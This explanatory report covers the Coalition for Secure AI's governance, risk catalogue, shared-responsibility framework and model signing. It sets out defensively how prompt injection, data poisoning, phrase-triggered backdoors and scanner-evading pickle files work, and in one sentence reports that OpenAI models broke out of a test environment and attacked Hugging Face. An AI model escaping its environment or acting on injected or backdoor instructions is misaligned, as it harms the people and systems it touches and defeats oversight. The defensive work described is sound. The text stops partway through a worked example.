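# The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI): its organisation, its guidance and how to use it

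## How the coalition was founded, what it covers and how it approves its guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry body that publishes free guidance and software tools for protecting AI systems from attack. It launched in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit standards organisation that sets the rules it works under. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia, along with many smaller security companies and a few universities.

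AI security, in the coalition's sense, means defending an AI system against people who want to steal it, corrupt it or use it for their own ends. Much of this is ordinary computer security, because a model is a set of files stored and run on servers. The rest concerns the way models learn and take instructions. In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. In model theft, an attacker copies the trained model. The coalition's charter also names several privacy attacks, including membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

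### Launch and membership

The coalition launched at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. Its six founding Premier Sponsors, the top paying tier, were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal (CoSAI, 2024). The other eight founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz.

The coalition grew quickly at first. Two months later, OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024) announced four new Premier Sponsors (EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler) and put the total at more than 30 partners. Palo Alto Networks and Snyk followed in 2025, according to Kalkine Media's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk*. Meta joined on 3 February 2026, when OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) put the total at more than 40 partners. The list of Premier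 Sponsors that February no longer included Palo Alto Networks or Protect AI.

The best guide to current membership is the roster of the Project Governing Board, the coalition's top body, to which every sponsor may appoint one person. In late November 2026 CoSAI's *Leadership Team* page showed nine Premier Sponsors: EY, Google, Humana, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal and Trend Micro. Meta's board member is Scott Bratsman, the security executive who spoke for the company when it joined. Intel, a founding Premier Sponsor, is now listed as an ordinary member. Chainguard, Wiz, Snyk and Zscaler have nobody on the roster. They may have left or may not have filled their seats, since appointing a board member is optional. More than 40 organisations have someone on the board.

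Sponsorship is cheap for these companies. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists the Premier rate as $70,000 a year. Other companies pay according to size, from $31,500 for those with 2,000 or more employees to $2,600 for those with fewer than ten.

### What the charter covers

In its charter, CoSAI describes AI security as "a fragmented endeavor" in which developers face inconsistent guidelines. To address this, it proposes shared practices, tools and methods that are free to everyone. Its work covers how to build, integrate, deploy and operate AI systems securely, but only where the risks are specific to AI.

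The charter also explicitly excludes misinformation, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), hateful or abusive content, bias, and the generation of malware or phishing messages. It groups these under "content safety". Roughly, the coalition deals with attacks on AI systems, and leaves aside the harm that a model's output can do when nobody has tampered with the model.

The boundary of CoSAI's scope is not entirely clear. Stopping a model from writing malware is out of scope, yet one of the founding aims was to help defenders withstand attackers who use AI. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* page also lists among its planned outputs some recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models, and "responsible scaling policies", a term AI developers use for commitments to add safeguards as their models grow more capable. Both are close to the limits of the charter.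 The board has little room to widen the scope, because OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow a project to amend its binding scope only to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it. CoSAI therefore could not take up misinformation under this charter.

Four working groups, which the coalition calls workstreams, divide the work:

- **Supply chain** deals with the data, models and software that go into an AI system, and with ways to record where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, including model signing.
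- **Defenders** works out which investments and countermeasures security teams need as both they and their attackers adopt AI.
- **Risk governance** compiles a catalogue of risks and controls (measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful), with a checklist and scorecard for organisations.
- **AI agents** develops secure designs for AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools.

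The first three workstreams date from the charter, and the agent workstream dates from 2025. The governance workstream began as "AI Security and Privacy Governance" and has since dropped privacy from its name and stated aim. The charter also allowed members to donate existing work, with Google's Secure AI Framework as an example. Google later donated parts of the framework.

The charter called for each founding workstream to contribute a survey of its field by the end of 2024. The 2025 announcement welcoming Palo Alto Networks and Snyk described a landscape paper as new, so at least part of that work came late.

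### From draft to release

The Technical Steering Committee and the Project Governing Board decide what the coalition publishes in its own name. The committee's experts oversee the workstreams and vote on their documents before the board does. On the board, each sponsor that takes up its seat has one vote, whatever it pays, and a representative of the committee also has one. CoSAI (2024) set out the committee's composition and the approval procedure in a governance document adopted in August 2024 and revised in October 2025.

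A CoSAI paper starts as a draft in a public GitHub repository, where anyone with an account can comment or report an error. Contributing text or code is free, but contributors must first sign a contributor licence agreement, and so must their employer if they write on its behalf. People from outside the sponsor organisations can also lead a workstream or serve as a maintainer, the editor who accepts or rejects changes. While the paper is a draft, the group works by "lazy consensus", meaning a change goes through unless somebody objects. Anyone proposing a major change is supposed to announce it on the mailing list and the group's Slack channel and allow at least seven working days for comments.

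Once a workstream wants to publish a paper, silence no longer counts as consent. The leads first get the contributors to agree, then ask the steering committee and the board to review the paper at the same time, for five days. Next, the committee holds a Full Majority Vote, which under OASIS definitions requires the support of more than half of all voting members, not just those present. A member who misses two meetings in a row without notice or a stand-in loses the vote, and regains it by attending two in a row. If the paper passes, the committee asks the board for approval, and the board opens a call for consensus lasting three to five days. The procedure also allows a formal majority vote at that point.

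By those numbers, a paper could clear the final stages in under two weeks, but the rules of OASIS Open, the coalition's host, require longer. The board must give all contributors at least fourteen days' notice before it starts a vote or consensus call to approve an official release, and it cannot delegate that approval to the steering committee. The coalition's own document commits its members to working within OASIS Open's rules where the two differ, so two weeks is the realistic minimum.

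Every Premier Sponsor and every founding sponsor may name one member of the steering committee. Non-sponsors may hold at most one seat for each active workstream, with a minimum of two seats, and the board chooses who gets them. The document still gives the maximum as three, for three workstreams, although the coalition now runs four. On the November 2026 roster, nine Premier Sponsors and seven other founding sponsors would be entitled to a seat. If all of them took one, sponsors would hold sixteen seats and non-sponsors at most four.

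In July 2026 CoSAI (2026) announced that three outside organisations had joined the committee: OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses; the Cloud Security Alliance; and the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development. The announcement describes their role as joining discussions about the technical roadmap and does not mention whether they vote.

### Guidance, standards and law

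Board approval makes a paper official guidance of the coalition but not an OASIS Standard, a separate status that requires a much longer process, set out in the OASIS Open handbook. The board first approves a Project Specification Draft, again after fourteen days' notice. It then promotes the draft to a Project Specification by a Special Majority Vote, which requires at least two-thirds of voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. Three organisations must next declare that they have used the specification successfully. A further board vote makes it a candidate, a 60-day public review follows, and the whole OASIS membership has a chance to object. A text that completes these stages becomes an OASIS Standard, which OASIS can then submit to international bodies such as ISO.

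The difference matters to anyone who builds on the work. When a text becomes a Project Specification, its contributors and the board's members promise not to enforce patents that an implementer would need to infringe. An ordinary release comes with only its copyright or software licence. The three declarations of use also give some evidence that a specification works in practice, whereas a guidance paper can be approved without such declarations.

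The coalition has not reported putting any output through the first formal stage. The nearest candidate is the Open Delegation & Identity Standard (ODIS), a specification for establishing who an AI agent acts for and what it may do. CoSAI held a working session on ODIS on 28 August 2026, with two live demonstrations, and afterwards asked the public to review the draft and build test versions (CoSAI, 2026). Its account of the session mentions no board vote. Despite its name, ODIS is for now a draft intended to become a standard.

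The coalition has not pointed to any law, regulator or procurement rule that cites its guidance. Its review of its second year would be a natural place to report one, but it covers papers, working groups and new committee members. OASIS Open tells the press that international policies and government procurement refer to many of its standards, but this is a general statement about finished OASIS Standards and does not apply to papers that have not become standards. A company that follows the coalition's guidance therefore does so by choice, or because a customer has asked it to.

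### Do the sponsors control the guidance?

An obvious objection to CoSAI's guidance is that companies that sell AI and AI security are writing the advice on how to buy and use both. QuilrAI, a member, sells gateways that control traffic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting AI models to outside tools, and the coalition publishes security guidance on MCP. Another member, Harden, sells security for AI coding agents, while a coalition subgroup writes guidance on AI-assisted coding. HackerOne's chief marketing officer holds its board seat. The sponsors are also open about wanting influence. On the coalition's home page, *Making AI Systems Secure for All*, PayPal's security chief speaks of helping to "shape the industry's guidelines and standards".

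The coalition has four safeguards against this, of which the open repositories are probably the strongest. OASIS rules require the project's discussions and records to be public and the outcome of every meeting to be noted, and they forbid deleting contributions. An outsider can therefore trace how a recommendation got into a paper and object before the vote. The record has gaps, though. The ODIS session took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the public cannot learn from that meeting which company argued for what.

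The coalition releases documents under CC-BY 4.0 and code under Apache 2.0, and both licences allow anyone to copy, alter and republish the work. A critic who thinks a paper favours vendors can therefore publish a corrected version, though without the coalition's endorsement.

The non-sponsor seats give outsiders limited influence. Sponsors appoint the people who fill them, and outsiders have only one vote on the board, because the steering committee must choose its one representative there from the non-sponsor seats. The no-solicitation rule keeps sales pitches out of meetings and events, but it doesn't stop a paper from recommending a type of product that its authors sell. The governance document doesn't require members to declare a commercial interest or to step aside because of one.

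A ten-person firm has the same board vote as Google, and no legal entity may hold more than one voting seat on the steering committee. Related companies can still hold separate seats. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, for example, each have one on the board. Five universities and research institutes also have board seats, among them Duke, the Technical University of Munich and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC. With so many direct competitors involved, it would be hard for one company to bend a paper towards its own product. The rules offer little protection against interests that most of these companies share, such as a preference for voluntary guidance over regulation, or for remedies that customers have to buy. Readers therefore have good reason to check whether they can put a recommended control in place without buying something, though none of this proves that any particular paper is slanted.

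### Neighbouring bodies

The charter commits the coalition to avoid duplicating the work of other groups, including the Frontier Model Forum and OpenSSF. The Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, concentrates on severe risks from the most advanced models, including the help a model might give to someone building a weapon. Those risks are largely about what models can do, which the coalition mostly does not cover. Its guidance is for the much larger number of organisations that build or run AI systems of any kind.

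OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, overlaps more with the coalition. It covers the security of open-source software in general. According to OpenSSF's *Organizational Structure Overview*, it works through open groups that produce guides and specifications, with separate projects for software. The coalition's supply chain workstream builds on SLSA, an OpenSSF framework for recording how a piece of software was produced, and extends it to AI models. Vincent Danen, Red Hat's member of the coalition's board, also sits on OpenSSF's governing board.

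The Open Secure AI Alliance is the newest group in CoSAI's field and potentially the most awkward for it. Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, found that their safeguards blocked the work, and switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The alliance drew the political lesson that defenders need capable open models they can inspect and run themselves. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* gives its purpose as building and sharing an open "defensive stack" of models, tools and techniques. The alliance is now a Linux Foundation project.

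The coalition mainly writes guidance and takes no side between open and closed models, while the alliance mainly collects code and argues for openness. Their work overlaps on incidents. In October 2025 the coalition published a framework for responding to attacks on AI systems. The alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would go further by creating a confidential channel for organisations to report incidents and near misses. The alliance could then warn those affected and spot recurring failures. Cisco, Nvidia and Red Hat, all coalition sponsors, helped lead the work to draft the proposal.

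Many of the coalition's sponsors have joined both. The launch list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* includes Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Red Hat and TrendAI, Trend Micro's name for its enterprise business. A longer list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* adds Lenovo, Zenity, Snyk, Wiz and Zscaler. The last three have sponsored the coalition but have no one on its November roster. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that by 4 August 2026 the alliance had more than 120 members, including Intel, and that Amazon was contributing two tools.

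Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by that date, and Nvidia's list has neither Meta nor PayPal. Muncaster (2026) writes in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the reasons are unclear. One plausible guess is that companies whose best models are closed see little to gain from a campaign for open ones. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each already have a vote on CoSAI's board, as does Nvidia.

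## Finding an AI system's risks and deciding who handles them

The coalition's main tool for finding risks is the CoSAI Risk Map, a catalogue that links the parts of an AI system to security risks, controls and the people responsible. It began as part of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which Google published in June 2023, about a year before the coalition launched. SAIF has six elements:

- Extend the security a company already has, such as access control, to its AI systems.
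- Include AI in the monitoring that detects attacks and in the plans for responding to them.
- Automate defences so that they keep pace with attackers.
- Apply the same controls across all of a company's platforms.
- Test controls continually and adjust them in light of the results.
- Judge each AI risk in the context of the business process around it.

These principles are too broad to tell a team where to look for weaknesses, and Google later added the *SAIF Risk Map*. It lists 15 risks, from data poisoning and model theft to "rogue actions", in which a model's output triggers an unintended action in a connected tool. For each risk, it shows where in the system the problem arises, where people might notice it and where they can reduce it. Data poisoning, for example, can happen before a company collects the data, during processing or in storage. Staff may spot it while filtering the data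 or evaluating the model, or only when the finished model misbehaves. The remedies apply early in the process and include cleaning the data and restricting who can change it.

Google describes prompt injection, by contrast, as inherent in AI models, because a model can confuse instructions with the data it reads. The suggested remedies are filtering the model's inputs and outputs and training it to resist these attacks. They make an attack less likely to succeed but do not remove the weakness.

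Google also offered a self-assessment questionnaire that took a few minutes and gave users a list of the risks relevant to them. It divided users into only two groups, model creators and model consumers.

### From Google to the coalition

CoSAI (2024) had treated SAIF as separate from its own work, but fourteen months after the coalition's launch, Google donated the data behind SAIF's risk map to it. OASIS Open announced the donation in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), dated 16 September 2025, though some secondary pages wrongly give the year as 2024. Google still publishes its own map of 15 risks, so there are now two versions, and they have diverged.

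CoSAI sorts the components of an AI system into four groups:

- **Data** covers the sources, filtering and storage of training data.
- **Infrastructure** covers the systems that store a model and run it.
- **Model** covers the model itself, its training and evaluation, and the tools and memory it draws on.
- **Application** covers the product people use, including any agent built into it.

In June 2026 the map had 23 components and 35 controls, and the controls referred to 36 different risks. Each control's entry names the components the control protects and the "personas", or standard roles, that should put it in place. Most entries also name specific risks, while a few controls apply to all risks. The entries are linked text files that software can read, and automatic checks look for broken links between them. A company can load the files into its compliance software, use them in automated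 security checks or give them to a language model as reference material.

In November 2025 CoSAI (2025) still listed the same 15 risks as Google. It has added 21 since then, and about half of them concern agents. These include agents that nobody has registered, agents caught in an endless loop of tool calls, and agents tricked into using their permissions for someone who lacks them. The coalition had already changed the components in October 2025, when it replaced a single box for agents and plugins with separate entries for the agent's reasoning core, tools, memory, retrieved documents, and input and output handling.

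Some additions filled known gaps. In the same November document, CoSAI acknowledged that the map did not cover weaknesses in vector stores, the databases from which many chatbots retrieve documents. OWASP already listed these weaknesses among its top ten risks for language models. The map now includes the poisoning of vector stores.

The number of roles also grew. In April 2026 the project's front page named two, Model Creator and Model Consumer. By June the controls used eight: model provider, data provider, platform provider, model serving, agentic provider (a supplier of software for building agents), application developer, governance and end user. The main description still gave the number as seven, and one passage still referred to the original two. Where the descriptions and the data files disagree, the data files are the better guide. The project had published no numbered releases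 by April, so a company that builds on the map should record the date of its copy.

The map also links its entries to four outside frameworks:

- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
- The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.
- STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for classifying threats.
- OWASP's top ten for language models.

This is useful to a company that already reports against one of them. But CoSAI describes the links as a best effort that the other bodies have not endorsed, so they need checking before anyone relies on them in an audit. For instance, the key to the NIST codes gives MS as "Manage", but NIST uses it for "Measure".

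### Using the map on a customer-service chatbot

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service chatbot that uses another firm's model over the internet. The chatbot answers questions using help pages and product reviews, and can look up a customer's order.

The retailer starts by choosing its persona. It is an application developer because it puts someone else's model into its own product. Its security and compliance staff also fill the governance role, since they decide how much risk is acceptable. The firm that supplies the model is the model provider, and it also handles model serving because it runs the model.

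The retailer then identifies its components. It controls the application, the handling of inputs and outputs, the pages the chatbot retrieves and the order-lookup tool. The model and the servers it runs on belong to the vendor. Because the chatbot uses a tool, the agent components also apply, including the system instructions that define what the chatbot may do.

The retailer now examines the risk of prompt injection. An attacker might type instructions into the chat, or hide them in a product review, to make the chatbot reveal other people's orders. The map links three controls specifically to this risk. It lists several roles for each control, so the last column below shows one sensible choice for this retailer.

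| Control | What it means for the chatbot | Roles on the map | Owner here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation and sanitisation | Screen messages and retrieved text for hidden instructions | Platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer | Retailer's chatbot team |
| Output validation and sanitisation | Check replies for other customers' data before sending them | Model serving, application developer | Retailer's chatbot team |
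| Adversarial training and testing | Train the model to resist attacks, and attack the chatbot before launch | Model provider, application developer | Model vendor for training, retailer's chatbot team for testing |

Seven more controls apply to every risk: red teaming (staged attacks on one's own system), threat detection, vulnerability management, incident response, risk governance, product governance, and internal policies and training. The retailer's governance staff would own most of these. It seems odd that the map assigns vulnerability management, which includes continually testing live systems, to governance staff and end users but not to the application developer. In practice, the retailer's engineers would have to do it.

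Searching by risk can also miss the control that matters most. The surest way to protect other customers' orders is to prevent the chatbot from accessing them. The map's control for this, Agent Permissions, is linked to rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure but not to prompt injection. The retailer will find this control only by looking up the possible harm as well as the attack.

The map doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, what a control costs or how much risk remains once the control is in place. Some entries are very brief. The whole description of input validation is "Block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models", while several newer agent controls have a long paragraph of requirements. The retailer therefore gets a good list of things to consider, but has to decide for itself what to pay for first. CoSAI recommends a four-phase method by Omar Santos, co-chair of its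 board, for turning the map into a working plan. The method starts with a risk assessment for each persona and goes on to build security into software development.

### Deciding who is accountable

The map can list four or five roles for a single control, which leaves room for dispute over who is responsible when something goes wrong. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which the board approved on 26 May 2026, addresses this problem. It extends an idea from cloud computing, where the provider secures the servers and the customer secures what it puts on them. AI systems often involve more parties, so the framework uses five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do some of the work.

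The framework includes a case very close to the retailer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability as follows:

- **The model provider** answers for how susceptible the base model is to prompt injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** answers for keeping its customers' processes separate, so that the damage does not spread.
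- **The application developer** answers for the guardrails, input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- **The deploying organisation** answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

The retailer built the chatbot and runs it, so it is both the developer and the deploying organisation and carries most of the responsibility. It could fairly complain if the vendor had hidden a known weakness, but it could not blame the model for its own failure to restrict access to the order database.

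The division of responsibilities would change if the retailer bought a finished chatbot as an online service. The seller would be responsible for the system instructions and the retrieved documents, and would design the safety systems. The retailer would still be responsible for the data it supplied, its usage policies and how it configured the product. In either case, shoppers have only light duties, such as following the usage policy and reporting problems.

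Accountability also shifts as a system becomes more autonomous, and the framework grades autonomy from L0 to L5. A chatbot that only provides information is at L0, and the user or the organisation is accountable for any action that follows. A chatbot that prepares refunds for staff to approve is at L2. The application developer becomes accountable for its behaviour and has to build the approval step. A chatbot that issues refunds alone, with staff handling only the exceptions, is at L4. The supplier of the agent software then shares accountability with the developer, and the retailer has to keep results from testing the chatbot's off switch monthly or after each deployment.

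Shared accountability at L4 is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party, and the framework has other inconsistencies. Its summary table labels every layer "provider-managed" for every type of cloud service, but also labels every layer "customer-owned" when a customer rents only basic computing infrastructure. For that case, the appendix puts the customer in charge of the operating system, the model serving and the guardrails, and the provider in charge of computing, storage and networks. The appendix is clearer than the table, so it is the better basis for drafting a contract.

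A contract is necessary because the framework sets no penalties and leaves liability and remedies to the law and to agreements between the parties. CoSAI's implementation plan allows 30 days to list AI systems and find gaps in responsibility, 90 days to put the framework in place, including changes to vendor contracts, and a further 12 months to make it routine. CoSAI also lists the evidence to request from each vendor. A model provider should supply documentation of the model and its training data, results from bias tests and red teaming, and a list of software components. A platform provider should supply an independent security audit, a summary of its penetration tests and its commitments on incident response. A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for a small retailer, but the exercise would at least show the retailer which risks it is accepting.

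One of the framework's examples falls outside the coalition's scope. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The chatbot had hallucinated, and nobody had attacked it. The example is still useful because it shows that a company can be liable to its customers for what its chatbot tells them, whatever the company has agreed with its suppliers.

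### What the risk-governance workstream has delivered

The risk-governance workstream is chartered to produce a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. CoSAI has also proposed that it produce responsible scaling policies, recommendations for executive risk committees, and a launch rubric for judging whether an organisation is ready to adopt AI securely. The published work closest to these outputs has mostly come from elsewhere.

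| Promised or proposed | Closest published work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | CoSAI Risk Map | Available, built on Google's data |
| Checklist | Implementation plan and evidence lists in the Shared Responsibility Framework | Partly covered by the defenders workstream |
| Scorecard | None announced | The Risk Map tool leaves out scores |
| Executive risk committee recommendations | Committee template in the Shared Responsibility Framework | Partly covered by the defenders workstream |
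| Launch rubric | None announced | Still a proposal |
| Responsible scaling policies | None announced | Still a proposal |

In July 2026, two years after the launch, CoSAI still said the workstream's contributors were "working to develop" the taxonomy, checklist and scorecard. The Risk Map has its own repository, and CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* presents the map as a foundation for all four workstreams.

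The Shared Responsibility Framework may have started in the governance workstream. An undated proposal in that group's repository, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, outlines a simpler version with three parties: customers, service providers and model providers. The proposal lists the idea as important for the workstream's next release, with an estimated writing time of a week or two. According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, the defenders workstream spent a year on the framework.

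The lack of a scorecard is partly deliberate. CoSAI has archived Google's questionnaire and replaced it with the Risk Map Explorer, which shows users the risks and controls for their role "without introducing scoring or maturity grades". There is a reasonable case for this, since a control that is vital to one company may be irrelevant to another, and a score that isn't based on data about likelihood would look more precise than it is.

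Under the charter, the scorecard was meant to help with monitoring and reporting, but a company's directors cannot tell from a list of relevant controls whether its protection has improved since last year. The retailer would need its own measure, such as the share of relevant controls that have a named owner and have passed a recent test.

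## Checking where a model came from and whether it was altered

The retailer in the last section's example used a vendor's model over the internet. A company that instead downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers has to check the files itself. Most such models come from Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million of them. The files may contain a program that attacks the computer that opens them, or somebody may have rigged the model to misbehave.

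### Why a downloaded model is a risk

Many developers save their models in pickle, a general-purpose file format of the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. These instructions run as soon as somebody loads the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011.

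Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who spoke for the coalition at the RSAC security conference, describe two malicious models that attackers put on Hugging Face in 2025 in deliberately corrupted pickle files. The corruption made a widely used scanner stop with an error instead of detecting the threat, but the harmful code still ran and gave the attackers remote control of any machine that loaded the model. In a related attack, people re-registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded malicious models under the old names. Those models then appeared in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues, where any company that fetched a model by name could receive the malicious version.

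Scanners look for functions on a list of known dangers, so an attacker can evade them by using one that isn't listed. Kellas and colleagues built two models that evaded leading scanners. A stricter defence is to allow only approved functions. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, has done this by default since late 2024. But of the 1,426 popular collections of pickle models that Kellas and colleagues examined, 15.4% contained a model that this default would block, and some software libraries switch it off for that reason. Their own tool works out which functions each library's models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

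A simpler remedy is to use a format that cannot hold code. Hugging Face released one, SafeTensors, in 2022. It stores only a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

A safe format does not stop someone from tampering with a model's weights. An attacker who alters the weights or poisons the training data can produce a model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. Nobody can find such a backdoor by reading billions of weights. Mihai Maruseac of OpenAI, who leads OpenSSF's work on AI, discusses this problem in the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026).

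### What the supply-chain paper recommends

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), which the coalition's board approved on 12 June 2025, surveys these dangers. It divides the AI supply chain into data, model, application and infrastructure, the same four groups as the Risk Map, and looks at each in two stages. The first stage is making the model, from collecting data to training, testing and storing it. The second is putting the model into a product and using it. Each of the eight combinations of group and stage has its own table of threats, remedies and consequences.

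CoSAI advises developers to keep a manifest, or itemised list, of their training data that gives each source, its version, its hash (a digital fingerprint, explained below) and every change made to it. They should also record the mixture, meaning how much weight training gives to each source, because an attacker who can increase the weight of a bad source can change the model without altering any of the data. A company that uses a model should record everything around it, including filters, document databases, caches and tools, and should refuse to deploy a model that has no record of its origin.

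CoSAI advises restricting who can change stored data and models, and logging every change. Training a large model takes a long time, so developers save copies called checkpoints along the way. An insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force a restart, so that training continues from the corrupted copy. CoSAI therefore recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them before reuse. It also warns companies against assuming a model is safe because they built it themselves.

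CoSAI recommends banning the pickle file format and suggests JSON, Protocol Buffers, ONNX and SavedModel as secure alternatives. The list strangely omits SafeTensors, which the same paper mentions elsewhere. Kellas and colleagues note that SafeTensors has had independent security audits. They add that ONNX and SavedModel allow operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, though nobody has seen this in a real attack. SafeTensors therefore looks like the better default for storing weights.

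The paper is a thorough list of what can go wrong, but it gives a small company little help in deciding what to do first. The approved version also contains a placeholder where a link to further material should be. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British report written partly at Oxford University, nonetheless lists the paper among the works that informed its description of the supply chain. In that project, 78% of participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The supporting survey had 18 respondents, so the figure is only a rough indication.

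### How signing works

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved on 29 September, sets out how developers should sign models and how users should check them, as CoSAI promised in the June paper. The method combines two standard cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces a hash of 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

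A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

CoSAI builds on these with attestations, which are signed statements that tie a claim about a model to the identity of whoever makes it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of claim:

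- In an integrity claim, the producer states that the model has a particular hash. Any later change to the model will contradict the claim.
- In a provenance claim, the producer states how it made the model and from which inputs, such as datasets or an earlier model.
- In a generic property claim, the producer states some other fact, such as the model's score on a named test.

The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the claim is true. CoSAI leaves users to decide whom to trust, and they can withdraw that trust from a producer who turns out to have lied. This gives producers a reason to be honest, but it doesn't protect the first users who are deceived.

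A model usually consists of several files. The producer calculates a hash for every file, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once, because a separate signature for each file would be awkward to check. Computers can calculate the hashes in parallel, which matters for very large models. Users can also check only the files they need, for example when a site offers the same model in several formats.

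CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends. If they wait until publication, an insider could alter the model first, and the signature would cover the altered version. A second signature at publication is still useful because it shows that the model went through the proper release process.

The user's check has four steps:

1. Compare the signer's identity with the company's list of publishers it trusts.
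2. Verify the signature on the manifest.
3. Recalculate the hash of each file and compare it with the manifest.
4. Compare any other claims with the company's own rules, which may include a ban on pickle files.

CoSAI recommends doing this straight after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

The paper also sets out three levels of maturity. At level 1, a producer signs the finished model as a whole. At level 2, it links that signature to those of the models and other components it built on, so that users can trace the model's ancestry. At level 3, it adds detailed claims about how it developed the model, and users' systems automatically accept or reject models based on those claims. The paper describes each level only briefly and gives no test for deciding which one a company has reached.

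CoSAI overstates some of the benefits of signing. It writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true only for users who check signatures and reject unsigned models, since the distributor could delete the signature. CoSAI also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but it gives no legal grounds for this, and a signature would make it easier to prove who released a faulty model.

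### The specification and the software

The coalition's paper gives advice. To follow it, a company needs a file format for signatures and a program that creates and checks them, both of which it has to get elsewhere.

The format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it in June 2025, three months before the board approved the coalition's paper. An OMS signature is a separate file that holds the manifest and the signature over it, so it works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. The specification belongs to OpenSSF, although Srinivasan and Rao list it among the outputs of the coalition's supply chain workstream. The confusion is understandable because Maruseac, then at Google, chaired the OpenSSF group and was also an editor of the coalition's paper.

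The program, model-signing, has one command to sign a model and another to verify it. It accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but its makers recommend Sigstore, an open-source system that removes the need to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the steps. The signer, a person or an automated training system, proves its identity through an existing login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in a log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, and a company that watches the log can notice if an insider signs a model in its name without permission.

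Provenance claims need more than a signature. Google (2023) pointed out that a signature leaves some of a user's questions about a model unanswered, and proposed adding SLSA, an OpenSSF framework. A build system that follows SLSA produces a signed record of the build process and all its inputs. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also explore how publishers could use Sigstore to prove facts about their training data. When the coalition's paper came out, model-signing did not yet support provenance records. According to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), the developers were still discussing how best to represent a model's ancestry. For now, model-signing is mainly useful for integrity claims, which correspond to level 1.

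### A worked example

Suppose a small developer publishes a model as three files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. The developer calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. An attacker then breaks into the site that hosts the model and alters the weights.

The retailer downloads the model, recalculates the hashes and gets the result below. (The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

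| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 91c4 | 3b07 | Fails |
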